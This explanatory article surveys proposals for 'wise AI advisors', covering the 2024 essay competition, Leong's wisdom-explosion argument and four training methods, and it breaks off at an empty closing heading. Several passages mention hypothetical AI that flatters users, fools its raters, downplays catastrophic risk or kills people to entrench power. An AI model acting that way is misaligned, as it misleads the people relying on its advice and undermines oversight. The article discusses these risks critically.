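# Wise AI Advisors: Proposals to Make AI Wise, or to Make People Wiser with AI

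## What is a wise AI advisor, and where did the idea come from?

A wise AI advisor is an AI system that gives wise advice while humans decide and act. Some writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, think such systems deserve far more work than they get. Much of the discussion grew out of a 2024 essay competition, whose organisers illustrated what they wanted with a plan that is smart but not wise. Each step is clever and follows from the one before, but the planner loses track of the original goal and ends up taking actions that defeat it. For example, a charity could improve its fundraising every year until it does nothing else.

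In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom as something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". He included noticing when an old ontology (the set of categories people use to think about a problem) has bad assumptions built into it. This narrow definition doesn't require warmth or long experience, and a planner with appalling aims could meet it. He defined philosophy as "trying to find answers by thinking things through", on questions whose answers nobody can observe. He was unsure whether automating wisdom and philosophy was one topic or several.

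It is hard to know how to judge an AI's philosophical work if nobody can observe the answers. Jimmy Alfonso Licon (2025), in *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future*, one of the winning essays, argued that philosophers who prize deep truths should help to build artificial philosophers and leave the search to them, since people have outsourced tasks for thousands of years. In *Synthetic Socrates?*, an interview with Licon, Allen Stairs (2024) pointed out that physicists have criteria for checking an artificial physicist, and asked what it would mean for an AI to solve the problem of free will. Licon suggested that people might judge an artificial philosopher as they judge human ones. He added that if this proved too hard, the failure might count against the view that philosophy accumulates truths at all. His first answer seems to hold only while human philosophers can follow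 the AI's arguments.

### Some basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. An aligned system can still be unwise if, for example, it does everything its user asks but fails to recognize that the user's plan will ruin them both.

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection, and then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A common later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of what they prefer. Raters tend to like agreement, so RLHF can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is a serious fault in an advisor. Someone who asks whether to leave a job often reveals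 the answer they hope for in how they word the question. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* (2024), another winning entry, Chris Leong thought questions about wisdom were especially likely to reveal the user's preferred answer in this way.

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government follows this policy when it funds better vaccines before it funds research on more contagious viruses. The policy makes sense only if the order in which technologies arrive matters and someone can change that order.

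### Who acts, and who becomes wiser

An advisor recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it, whereas an agent acts on its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the generalist agents that leading companies want to build as systems able to plan, act and pursue goals on their own across almost all the tasks humans can do. They proposed a non-agentic system as a safer foundation. Leong makes the same distinction in *Wise AI Wednesdays*, a series of posts he began in 2025, where he focuses on advisors "as opposed to agents that act directly in the world". An advisor might be as capable as an agent. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an advisor is effectively an agent if an official approves all its recommendations without reading them.

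David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the competition's judges, drew a different distinction in his closing remarks for AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024). He separated the goal of improving human thinking from the goal of making AI wise, or having it reach philosophical conclusions on our behalf. A system can serve the first goal without being wise itself, and his examples were an AI that maps the philosophical literature and a set of tools that support government decisions. After reading the entries, he was more optimistic that people could achieve the second goal but more hesitant about whether they should, partly because Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024) argues that wise intuitions are hard to check. Manley also thought the two goals overlap, because the easier it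 is for a person to follow and check each step of an AI's reasoning, the more its output improves human reasoning as well.

Wise AI advisors fall on both sides of Manley's distinction, since the system has to supply the wisdom and its purpose is to improve human decisions. Jordan Arel's *Designing Artificial Wisdom* (2024) blurs the distinction further by counting as artificial wisdom any AI system that substantially increases wisdom in the world, which includes both a literature map and an AI that is itself wise. Arel's second definition of wisdom is having good terminal goals (things wanted for their own sake) and good sub-goals. Cotton-Barratt's definition doesn't cover terminal goals.

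### Four dangers

The organisers hoped that work on wisdom and philosophy would help guard against four dangerous errors, two by humans and two by AI systems.

People sometimes take unwise actions that others could have predicted they would regret. Cotton-Barratt expected such mistakes to matter most around AI itself, where the situations will be new and experience will be a poor guide. He gave no specific case, but one example would be a government that fears falling behind a rival, hands control of its power grid to an AI system its engineers have tested for two weeks, and then cannot take control back. Trusted advice might make such mistakes less common, but the government would still have to ask for it and follow it despite being in a hurry.

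Human philosophical errors are practical decisions that go wrong because of a mistaken view on a philosophical question. The organisers' example was AI consciousness and rights. Legislators may have to decide whether an AI system can suffer before philosophers agree on what would settle the question. If they wrongly decide that it can't, they permit cruelty on a huge scale. The opposite mistake would protect machines that feel nothing, possibly in ways that harm people. Good automated philosophy could help legislators understand the question better before they have to decide.

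Cotton-Barratt gave the example of an unwise AI system that kills everyone to entrench its power, then regrets it on reflection. With more wisdom, it might have held back. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the call objected that a wiser system with unaligned goals would be more dangerous, since wisdom and human-centred ethics are separate. An organiser conceded that wisdom "might not be straightforwardly safety-increasing" and invited entries on when it does increase safety. The commenter seems to be right. Cotton-Barratt's example works because his system had, on reflection, a reason to keep humans alive. Wisdom would only help a system with no such reason make fewer mistakes in carrying out its plan.

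The strangest of the four cases is an AI making a philosophical error, such as one about acausal trade. This is a proposed kind of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect one another, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. Philosophers dispute whether it makes sense. If superintelligent systems come to run much of the world, they could err badly by wrongly engaging in it or wrongly refusing to. Better understanding of such errors might lead to AI that is more competent at philosophy, and might help people agree on which parts of thinking they should not delegate to AI at all.

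Cotton-Barratt declined to rank the dangers, saying the area was too little explored, but saw the chance that the same work might help with several of them as a point in the topic's favour. That is a fair reason to start studying the topic. It is less useful for choosing what to build, because a decision aid for ministers and a superintelligence with sound views on acausal trade are very different engineering projects.

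### Is this ordinary capabilities work?

Many people in AI safety believe that more capable AI brings the dangers closer, and a system that makes fewer large mistakes is more capable. Cotton-Barratt accepted that this objection might apply to wiser AI. He agreed that wisdom is a kind of capability and that high performance probably needs more advanced general abilities than AI had in 2024. But he argued that, at any given level of general ability, a system's capacity for wisdom could keep pace or lag, and he worried about worlds in which people can automate smart actions well before wise ones. On this view, the problem is at least partly one of differential technological development, and the aim is to develop wisdom earlier relative to everything else.

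The reply depends on a method that raises wisdom more than general ability, and the call did not include one. Such a method may be hard to find, as one of the winning entries shows. Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel argued that to do philosophy well, language models need "cross-context deduction", roughly the ability to draw conclusions from premises in separate contexts. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, enjoyed the paper but guessed that success would be bad on balance, because it would advance dangerous capabilities more than the gain to philosophy could justify.

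### The competition

The idea was older than the competition. Before the era of large language models, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who also sat on the panel, had founded the non-profit Ought to work on how AI could advance wisdom in particular. In January 2024, Forethought's *Project ideas* proposed ways for AI to help humanity reach correct and well-considered beliefs, including an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions.

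Cotton-Barratt published his call on 16 April 2024 with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and set a deadline of 14 July. He invited work on automating wisdom, automating philosophy, research that would help prepare for either, and institutions that might support it. One suggestion was a "science of philosophy", in which researchers would test models on new questions while withholding the true answers. Entrants could use AI if they disclosed it, and could submit a fictional business plan if that suited their idea.

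The panel began with five judges: Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit; Nguyen, who researches how AI systems make decisions; Manley; Brad Saad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute; and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy. Dai withdrew from the formal judging because of timing issues. AI Impacts, which announced the results on 28 October 2024, said the competition drew 90 entries, only one of which was obviously written by a language model alone.

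The judges divided the $25,000 into four top prizes of $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000, and ten runner-up prizes of $500. In the call for entries, the organisers had promised $10,000 and $5,000 for the best two entries, $2,000 for the best in each of four categories, and four runner-up prizes of $500. The judges found it easier to agree on the top four than on their order, so the organisers divided $20,000 among those four according to the judges' average views. They gave the rest to ten runners-up because many entries seemed to deserve a prize. The categories had also proved unnatural, since many entries belonged to more than one. The organisers could drop the category prizes without breaking their promise to the best entry in each, because the top four covered every category and the smallest top prize exceeded $2,000.

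| Prize | Author | Entry | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | Rudolf Laine | *Wisdom, amortised optimisation, and AI* | Much of wisdom applies past data and computation instead of searching afresh |
| $6,000 | Thane Ruthenis | *Towards the operationalization of philosophy & wisdom* | Working definitions of both, with a tentative formal model |
| $4,000 | Chris Leong | Two essays on training wise AI systems | Four training approaches, and the prospect of AI that keeps improving its own wisdom |
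| $3,000 | Gabriel Recchia | *Should we just be building more datasets?* | Collect training examples for skills such as spotting errors |
| $500 | Jordan Arel | *Designing Artificial Wisdom* | A research organisation that gradually automates its own work |
| $500 | Richard Yetter Chappell | *Philosophy's Digital Future* | An AI-made map of philosophy that shows which objections remain unanswered |
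| $500 | Jimmy Alfonso Licon | *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future* | Philosophers who want truths should help build artificial philosophers |
| $500 | Paal Fredrik S. Kvarberg | *The Web of Belief* | Networks of probabilities that show what supports an argument's premises |
| $500 | Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley | *Wise AI support for government decision-making* | Systems that answer the questions officials should have asked |
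| $500 | Jacob Sparks | *Machines and moral judgement* | Good general AI needs real moral reasoning, which current systems lack |
| $500 | Maximilian Noichl | *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: to orient ourselves in thinking* | A prototype that maps writing on the philosophy of AI |
| $500 | Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel | *Cross-context deduction* | A reasoning skill that models need for philosophy, with proposed tests |
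| $500 | Maria Avramidou | *Evolutionary perspectives on AI values* | Evolution does not show that AI must become selfish |
| $500 | Oscar Delaney | *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* | Prefer AI that reasons carefully and openly to AI with wise intuitions |

Avramidou's essay is the furthest from the theme. It is about value drift, the possibility that an AI's values change over time, and uses examples from evolution to argue against the claim that selection pressures will inevitably make AI selfish. Nguyen thought the topic was important and neglected, though somewhat outside the competition's scope, and was not persuaded that the evolutionary arguments apply to AI.

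Stuhlmüller, one of the judges, wanted work that offered conceptual clarification, sound reasoning and a connection to experiments or working systems, and he thought the essays had between one and one and a half of these three features on average. He also noted that no essay seemed to directly address some of the call's best questions, especially those on preparatory research and on institutions. Saad, another judge, had been somewhat sceptical that automating wisdom was a fruitful line of research, but the entries persuaded him that it deserved at least a little more work than the very little it was getting. Leong was among those who continued working on it, and by the time he announced his weekly series on 29 May 2025, he was trying to build a research field around the subject.

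## Why would wise advisors be a priority alongside alignment?

Leong made his first case for the new field in half of his prize-winning entry, as a reply to the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* suggests that leading AI companies may be making a grave mistake by aiming for an intelligence explosion, and that they should perhaps aim for a "wisdom explosion" instead.

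He meant roughly the same runaway process "but with wisdom instead", and admitted that this definition was vague. The main difference, on his account, is that an intelligence explosion takes place inside a single AI system, whereas wisdom could grow among people and AIs working together, within one organisation or across several. He preferred several because they could pool their resources and steer the world through many steps instead of one dramatic act.

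### The argument in outline

Leong wrote the essay as a set of notes. Premises 1 to 5 below support his claim that pursuing an intelligence explosion probably ends in catastrophe. The rest support his claim that a wisdom explosion would be safer to pursue and might be possible.

1. AI capabilities inevitably spread, because the open-source community is strong, researchers build careers by publishing, and espionage is hard to prevent.
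2. Attack beats defence, since an attacker needs to get lucky only once.
3. As capabilities spread, leading actors have to race to keep their lead.
4. Racing favours the reckless. They gain resources by charging ahead, while responsible actors need time to work out what would be wise.
5. Governments adapt too slowly, and reckless actors use their political influence to push for unwise policies.
6. Work on wisdom advances dangerous capabilities less, because a wise system might need only a fairly weak base model.
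7. Malicious and reckless actors are less likely to want wisdom technology.
8. Reckless actors who did want it would be worse at building it, since the people involved are part of the system and have to be fairly wise themselves.
9. If they got it anyway, they might not know what to do with it, or it might make them see their own foolishness.
10. Responsible actors could use it to persuade reckless ones without manipulating them.
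11. Wisdom compounds, because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question.

Premise 1 creates a problem for the second half of the argument. If capabilities inevitably spread, then wisdom technology presumably spreads too, and Leong can't rely on responsible people keeping it to themselves. His argument therefore requires the technology to be fairly harmless even when irresponsible people use it. It also requires the technology to arrive in time, because one group's pursuit of wisdom doesn't by itself stop other groups from racing.

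### How much intelligence does wisdom need?

Leong argued that the wisest people his readers know don't all have massive "cognitive firepower". If wisdom in AI doesn't require it either, people might be able to trigger a wisdom explosion before anyone triggers an intelligence explosion, using smaller models that are perhaps easier to control.

The comparison with people seems unreliable. A wise grandmother of average intelligence still has a great deal of general ability that a weak model lacks. Her wisdom is also likely to be about things she has watched for decades, such as marriages and money. But a minister deciding whether to let a company run a dangerous AI experiment needs an advisor that understands the experiment.

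Leong conceded in a footnote that OpenAI's newly released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made it less likely that a wisdom explosion could start at a lower level of capability. He thought o1 pointed to a greater role for computation spent while a model is answering, but he didn't explain the connection. Presumably, if a modest base model can become much more capable by thinking for longer, choosing one no longer keeps capabilities low. Models that reason this way have since become standard, so the concession matters more now than it did in 2024.

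### Would reckless actors ignore wise advice, or learn from it?

Leong assumed that reckless actors would either ignore wisdom technology and gain nothing from it, or acquire it and be reformed by it. He imagined that, once reformed, they might delete their model, hand it to someone more responsible, or start to behave better.

In a third case, a reckless company takes the advice that helps it win and ignores the rest. It might ask how to avoid a costly lawsuit or which rival to buy, but never whether it should be racing. Leong noted that a more capable system could suggest better questions, but that its owners might ignore it. A malicious actor is worse still. If a terrorist group already knows what it wants, good advice wouldn't reveal that it was being foolish and would only help it make fewer mistakes. Leong simplified by dividing actors into "responsible & wise" and "irresponsible &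 unwise", which leaves out actors who are competent but malicious.

In a 2025 draft on *Chris_Leong’s Shortform*, his page of shorter posts on the forum LessWrong, Leong was more cautious about misuse. He expected the benefits and side effects of wisdom-related capabilities to vary hugely, with some capabilities harmful on balance and some extremely hard to judge. He accepted that advisors could help malicious and reckless people do damage faster, but still thought they would improve the relative position of defenders, who can put many precautions in place before they need them. This is a reasonable hope where the precautions are known and easy to take, but it fits poorly with his earlier premise that attackers have a strong advantage.

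### Does wisdom compound?

Wisdom plausibly helps people acquire more wisdom. Someone who is good at choosing advisors will get better advice, and may then choose even better advisors. But this can lead to an explosion of wisdom only if the gains don't shrink too quickly.

Suppose that each unit of wisdom gained makes it possible to gain another *r* units in the next round. If *r* is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. The total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1, and grows without limit when *r* is at least 1. Leong gave reasons to think that *r* is above zero, but none that bear on whether it is near 1. His argument might hold even if it isn't, since he guessed that saving the world would require superhuman wisdom, but not *that* superhuman. A loop that levels off after doubling a group's wisdom could still be very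 valuable.

Errors may compound too. Leong acknowledged that intelligence is easier to train, because developers can use problems with known answers or a simulator, but he argued that they can use the same things to train wisdom if they are more careful. A group that can't check its answers, though, may mistake growing agreement for growing wisdom. If its members slightly prefer advisors who share their politics, each round of choosing advisors could make the group more confident and more wrong. Leong saw something like this danger. He thought the minimum level of wisdom needed to start the process was mostly a matter of not being too ideological to escape a fixed set of beliefs, which may be a modest requirement, although people who don't meet it rarely know that they don't.

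In the essay, Leong left open whether a wisdom explosion is a coherent concept and planned to address this in a later post. He thought the idea was worth debating even if incoherent, because the debate might expose hidden assumptions. In the 2025 draft, the explosion is only the best case, and Leong agreed that nobody was likely to persuade all the major companies to pursue wisdom instead of intelligence.

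### Speed, uncertainty and vulnerability

The 2025 draft "Why the focus on wise AI advisors?" makes a different main argument, which doesn't depend on a wisdom explosion. Leong wrote it, with Christopher Clay as editor, and acknowledged that it was closer to a manifesto than a balanced analysis. It claims that unaided human wisdom is far from sufficient for the decisions that advanced AI will force on people, for three reasons.

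- **Speed.** AI is developing quickly, both in absolute terms and relative to governments, which are slow to agree on anything. AI agents may also act too fast for people to regulate them.
- **Uncertainty.** Experts disagree deeply about what will happen and what to do. Money, status and the need for meaning distort the debate, and falling trust in experts makes it harder to settle.
- **Vulnerability.** AI is so general that it creates many different threats, and an attacker can choose whichever one society is worst at resisting.

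These make each other worse. With plenty of time, people could resolve some of their disagreements, or learn from their mistakes as they have with other technologies. Leong calls this learning by hindsight, and thinks that fast progress forces people to rely on foresight instead. The number of threats matters as well. If there were ten independent threats and humanity had a 95% chance of handling each, it would have only about a 60% chance of handling them all. (These figures are an illustration. Real threats are not independent, and many mistakes are recoverable.)

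The case for needing more wisdom is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that AI advisors are the best way to get it. Leong considered some alternatives and thought that people could not agree on a pause, or on when to end one, without a major increase in wisdom. He also thought that tackling threats one by one, or relying on improvements in human wisdom alone, would be too slow. But getting powerful people to build, trust and obey wise advisors also requires a good deal of agreement, and a government too divided to accept a pause may be too divided to accept an advisor that recommends one.

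Fast AI progress also counts against the proposal. In a footnote, Leong accepted that if advanced AI is extremely close, there will be no time for his more ambitious ideas, and people might be limited to changing a chatbot's instructions or interface. He thought advisors might do even more good if progress were slow. The argument is strongest if AI arrives too fast for ordinary human learning to keep up, but slowly enough for someone to build the advisors first.

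Leong published *Beyond Human Wisdom* on 1 April 2026, using the same triad to describe the challenge. *Beyond Human Wisdom* did poorly with readers, scoring 6 on the Effective Altruism Forum and −11 on LessWrong, where users vote posts up or down, according to the links listed under *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*. The scores don't distinguish between dislike of the argument and dislike of its presentation. The 2025 draft was full of emojis and jokes, which Leong defended at some length.

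### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Leong mostly imagines a coalition of responsible groups with better advice than everyone else. Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, wants everyone to have good advice. His argument has three conditions: people trust their AI advisors, the advisors deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and they share enough of these methods to trust one another's reasoning. If these conditions hold and an intelligence explosion is dangerous, he argues, the advisors will say so, and humanity can coordinate to avoid it.

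He sketched two ways this might happen. In one, every member of the public has an advisor and realises that everybody else is hearing similar things. People who had kept their worries to themselves find that a large majority agrees with them, and the resulting pressure halts the race. In the other, governments use advisors to understand their strategic situation, including what their rivals would do if they felt threatened. The advisors could also suggest hardware and institutions for verifying that each side is keeping its promises.

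Shared truth is enough to solve some coordination problems. If two companies would both rather stop as long as the other stops, they only need confidence in each other. But if each would rather race *whatever* the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and even perfect advice would be to race. To stop, they would need an enforceable agreement that changes their incentives. Goldhaber's verification schemes could help with that, but someone would still have to impose penalties. People may also agree on the risk but want different things. For example, an ageing dictator might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe that his citizens would not.

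Goldhaber said that nobody should build advisors to promote a particular policy, since people would then have no reason to trust them. He also worried that it may be too hard to check that advice is wise, that many groups will falsely advertise their AI as truthful, and that people who rely on advisors may gradually give up making decisions. Another worry was that AI companies would have an incentive to build advisors that subtly play down catastrophic risks.

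Some people also make a more modest case for using AI to do the high-level strategic thinking that consultants, policy analysts and public intellectuals do now. They consider work on this neglected, important, tractable and relatively safe. Many of the best human analysts rely on public information and careful reasoning, which AI should be able to imitate, and a system only has to do better than the people decision-makers already listen to. It could be useful even while mediocre, and become more useful as it earned trust.

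This case doesn't depend on a wisdom explosion or worldwide agreement. But better analysis seems safe partly because most people pay little attention to good analysis, so it would change the world slowly. That inattention also makes it less important. When leaders make bad decisions because of vanity or a conflict of interest, somebody has often already told them the right answer.

### Would it happen anyway?

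In a long reply on Leong's short-form page, one commenter welcomed the idea but questioned how much special effort it needs. They expected wiser advisors to arrive by default, with little or no extra effort. Simple prompts, and software that takes a model through several steps, could largely turn a model's knowledge into wisdom. Companies also have a reason to train for it, because good advice is worth money. The commenter already felt wiser for using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, because it gave them broader context for any decision.

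Leong argued in his draft that companies have an incentive to flatter chatbot users because the average user knows little about the background to a question. He thought that a product built for critically important decisions would create better incentives, even if the same company made it. He also argued that the profit motive is much stronger for raw capabilities than for wise advisors, and that a delay of a few months in developing an advisor could leave people without one for a crucial decision.

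AI companies now say they want their models to have good judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI used five values to reorganise its description of how its models should behave, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and lists wisdom among the company's hopes for the model. This supports the commenter's view of what companies intend, but it is weaker evidence of what they will achieve. A model can judge very well when to refuse a request and still give poor advice on national strategy. Goldhaber's worry about incentives also remains, since the advice companies are least likely to perfect by default is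 that they should be slowed down or regulated.

The same commenter thought that a focus on wisdom avoids the hard part of alignment, though they considered it useful as "a supplement not a substitute". A wiser AI may be better at achieving its goals and still have the wrong ones. Leong replied in the draft that advisors might need less powerful models, that humans could compensate for the advisors' flaws, and that advisors could help with alignment research. He acknowledged that relying on them for alignment research is circular, since people would first need advisors they could trust. The argument about less powerful models depends on the doubtful premise that wisdom needs little raw capability.

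If wise advisors are only a supplement, their priority depends on how much they take away from other work. Leong believed they would take very little, because start-ups could do much of the work, non-profits could attract new funders, and the subject would draw in new talent. He left himself a note to check the claim about talent.

The commenter's third worry was that false wisdom is harmful. An AI that flatters alignment researchers could encourage them in a bad plan, and they could reward it for the encouragement, until they got alignment badly wrong. This had become one of the commenter's main explanations of how AI might end in disaster. The commenter therefore preferred AI that helps people think over AI that is wiser than people, which users would simply have to trust. Leong agreed that people with wise advisors were a more promising goal, at least at first, than wise agents acting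 alone, but said he had not yet decided how best to use the technology beyond that.

Another reply in the thread suggested that wisdom in his sense was almost identical to capabilities, only with fewer mistakes and more attention to context. Leong seems to have come to take this possibility seriously. In undated comments elsewhere, he worried that most wisdom capabilities might speed up AI development, and that a lack of them might be a key bottleneck. He also named a criticism that "deeply" worried him: "Great plan… for Nov 2022". OpenAI released ChatGPT that month.

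## How could an AI be trained to give wise advice, and can the result be tested?

Leong's case depends on having a way to build an advisor, and the other half of his prize-winning entry compares four methods. He called the methods "obvious" and his verdicts on them "hot-takes". The verdicts are guesses, made before anyone had tried the methods side by side.

In imitation learning, a developer picks people it considers wise and trains a model to reproduce what each of them would say. Leong's rough plan is to fine-tune an ordinary base model on clean text, then on serious writing such as published philosophy, then on everything available from the chosen people, and finally to make a separate version for each person. A user can consult several versions at once or have them debate. Leong hoped to avoid reinforcement learning altogether, but accepted that this might not be possible.

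The direct approach applies the usual chatbot training to wisdom. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of wise answers, then use RLHF with people rating how wise its outputs are. In the principled approach, developers first research what wisdom consists of, then train a model to give advice that follows the principles they find. In the much less ambitious scattergun approach, developers collect a fixed set of wise sayings and anecdotes, and the model learns from users' ratings which ones to show.

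### One decision, four advisors

In an invented example, a health minister must decide by Friday whether an AI system should take over sorting emergency calls nationwide. The system did well in a six-week trial in one city, the call centres are short of staff, and she would like to announce the rollout before an election.

The imitation advisor gives the minister simulations of a retired ambulance chief and an engineer who spent decades investigating rail accidents. The simulated chief recommends introducing the system now because callers already wait too long. The simulated engineer asks what happens when the system fails at 3 a.m. in a town that has laid off its call staff. The minister still has to settle the disagreement, but she can call the real engineer to check whether the engineer would have raised that concern.

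The minister asks the directly trained advisor, "Is there any serious reason to delay?" In training, raters rewarded balanced answers that reached the conclusion the user hoped for, so the model gives one fluent answer that recommends going ahead with strong oversight. This may be right, but nobody will know for a year or two, and the raters never found out how the similar answers they rewarded turned out.

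Suppose the team behind the principled advisor found two sound principles: prefer reversible steps, and ask who would bear the consequences of a mistake. Its advisor sensibly recommends extending the trial to three more cities while keeping all the human staff. But the team had no principle about elections, so the advisor never mentions the minister's reason for hurrying.

The scattergun advisor shows her "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost", which cancel each other out, and a warning not to take down a fence until you know why somebody put it up. The warning might prompt her to ask what call staff do that the trial didn't measure.

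Leong judged the approaches on several criteria, including adversarial optimisation and coherence. Adversarial optimisation is his worry that a model trained hard to seem wise will learn to fool its judges. Coherence, which he called "holisticity", means that the advice comes from one consistent outlook. Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development, but a mixture of their advice could be foolish for either purpose.

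| | Imitation | Direct | Principled | Scattergun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Depends on who agrees to take part | High | High in theory, much lower if the principles are incomplete | Weak |
| Feasibility | Standard method, but accuracy and good data are hard to get | Very feasible | The team probably never finishes | Very feasible |
| Risk of adversarial optimisation | Lower | High | Lower than direct, but people still rate the outputs | Limited, because the text is fixed |
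| Generalisation to new situations | Probably very good | Debatable | Perhaps the best if complete, with huge blind spots if not | Rather poor |
| Coherence | Probably good | Poor, because it merges many raters' views | The best if complete | Poor |

### Why Leong prefers imitation

Leong's main reason is that "X would say Y" is easier to check than "Y is wise". A developer can ask the real person, or withhold some of a dead author's writings and see whether the model predicts them. Checking that advice is wise may take years and many different situations. Records of what someone said are also more reliable than records of what was best. If the model does learn to deceive, he thought it less harmful for people to be misled about what X would say than about what is true.

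These are real advantages, but they concern the accuracy of the imitation. If the engineer confirms that she would have given the same advice, the minister still doesn't know whether she is right. Whether the advice is wise depends on who was chosen to be imitated, and her confirmation doesn't test that choice.

Leong replied that the direct approach already depends on somebody's choice of raters, and that naming the people makes the subjectivity visible. Different groups could choose different advisors, and the early advisors could help find who was missing. This visibility helps a user who wants to be challenged, but it also makes it very easy for a minister to pick a panel from her own party.

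*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system called MedEthEx. A medical ethicist trained it by scoring possible responses to cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, against four moral duties and marking the right one. The system then worked out a rule that fitted all her judgements. But it needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Leong's separate model for each person avoids this problem, but leaves the user to deal with the disagreement.

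Good training data may also be hard to get. Many historical figures left a lot of writing, but they can't answer follow-up questions, and the wisest living people may refuse to take part. Leong would ask willing participants about the cases where the model is most uncertain about their views, have them revisit apparent contradictions, and get them to write out steps of reasoning they would normally skip. This sounds like a lot of work for busy people. Paying them may also tempt them to give the answers the developer wants.

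The hardest cases are questions the person never faced. Leong argued that choosing a person also means choosing how they recognise and handle unfamiliar situations. That is plausible for a living person, since the engineer could visit a call centre before she answered. Her simulation has only her past words and whatever documents the developer supplies, and it may reproduce her confidence about railways on a subject where she would have had none. Withheld writings are a poor test of this because they cover only questions the person did take up.

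The judges were not persuaded by the argument for imitation. In comments that AI Impacts published, Nguyen valued the comparison of methods more than that argument, and suspected that the bullet points hid gaps in the reasoning. Saad had nominated the entry for a top prize because it weighed rival proposals and their obstacles, and he wanted people to implement some of the proposals. After this feedback, Leong reduced the emphasis on imitation.

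By May 2025 he had taken imitation out of the name of his research direction. He still found it particularly promising, but thought it would be arrogant to settle on one path without much more investigation. This was the right decision, given how little anyone had tested.

### Proposals for narrower tools

Several other winning entries proposed work that a small team could start without first defining wisdom. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Gabriel Recchia proposed collecting examples of skills that help prevent large errors, such as spotting false statements, recognizing arguments that mislead by leaving facts out, and noticing harmful side effects. In his example, a business plan to buy a rare mineral sounds reasonable, but the purchase would take nearly all of the world's supply, and some cancer treatments depend on the mineral.

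Recchia also wanted models to recognise that an argument has gone wrong even if they can't find the faulty step. A student does this by putting a solution back into the original equation and seeing that the two sides don't match. To get training examples, a developer could have a model plant subtle errors in correct arguments and keep the flawed arguments that fool the same model. The developer would then train on arguments from several fields and test on others, to see whether the skill carries over.

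He saw that a malicious user could also exploit these skills. He was fairly comfortable drawing out an ability a model already had, but less comfortable if the data turned out to make models much better at planning in general.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic. Experts marked each long solution as correct or identified its errors. Leading models varied in how well they could criticise the solutions, so researchers can use a model that is weak on a dataset to judge a stronger one. This is a good way to study whether a less capable supervisor can oversee a more capable system. A minister's plan is harder to annotate, because experts may not agree on where its errors are.

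Arel's *Designing Artificial Wisdom* relies on workflows, which are sequences of prompts that take a model through a task in steps. In his example, a research organisation generates thousands of ideas, using popular Wikipedia pages as analogies. The system drops the hopeless ones, develops the others into research agendas, checks them for biases and compares them in pairs until about a hundred remain for people to judge. The organisation would automate more of its work as it learned which workflows succeed. People can read the text each step produces, but they can't see the model's internal workings.

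Arel asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how to improve the plan and published the answer, which he liked. Its suggested measures included accuracy, novelty, speed and consistency. Arel added that the measures should also try to capture wisdom itself, which he expected to be very difficult. Otherwise, a workflow that optimises for speed and novelty could produce many new mistakes.

Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley wanted organisations that advise governments, such as RAND, to start building decision-support systems now. These would begin by summarising and clarifying what human experts think. Later they might steer the discussion, and eventually they might supply most of the expert discussion themselves. The first stage is useful and easy to check, but by the last stage there may be few human experts left to do the checking.

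Kvarberg proposed Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that support it. Suppose the invented minister thinks there is a 60% chance that the trial city resembles the rest of the country. The launch has a 90% chance of being safe if it does and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a safe launch is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. If she learns that the city has unusually good phone coverage and lowers her 60% to 30%, the chance of a safe launch falls to 55%. She can use the network to see which premise deserves more research, but not to find a premise that nobody put in. Kvarberg had already built and tested prototypes. Nguyen liked the proposal but doubted that the tool would have a big effect.

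Chappell's map of philosophy would place every paper in the PhilPapers database by what it contributes and what it cites. Philosophers could see where a debate divides and get credit for filling a real gap, not only for getting papers past reviewers. Noichl's pilot mapped some of the writing on the philosophy of AI, and Saad saw it as partial proof that Chappell's idea could work.

Popper and von Stengel proposed tests and possible training methods for cross-context deduction, the reasoning skill that Nguyen feared would advance dangerous capabilities. Manley objected, more basically, that a "context" in the paper is roughly a field or a source of information for people, but the text supplied in the prompt for a language model. Even if human philosophers often combine ideas from different fields, it doesn't follow that models need a special ability to combine information across prompts.

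### From essays to projects

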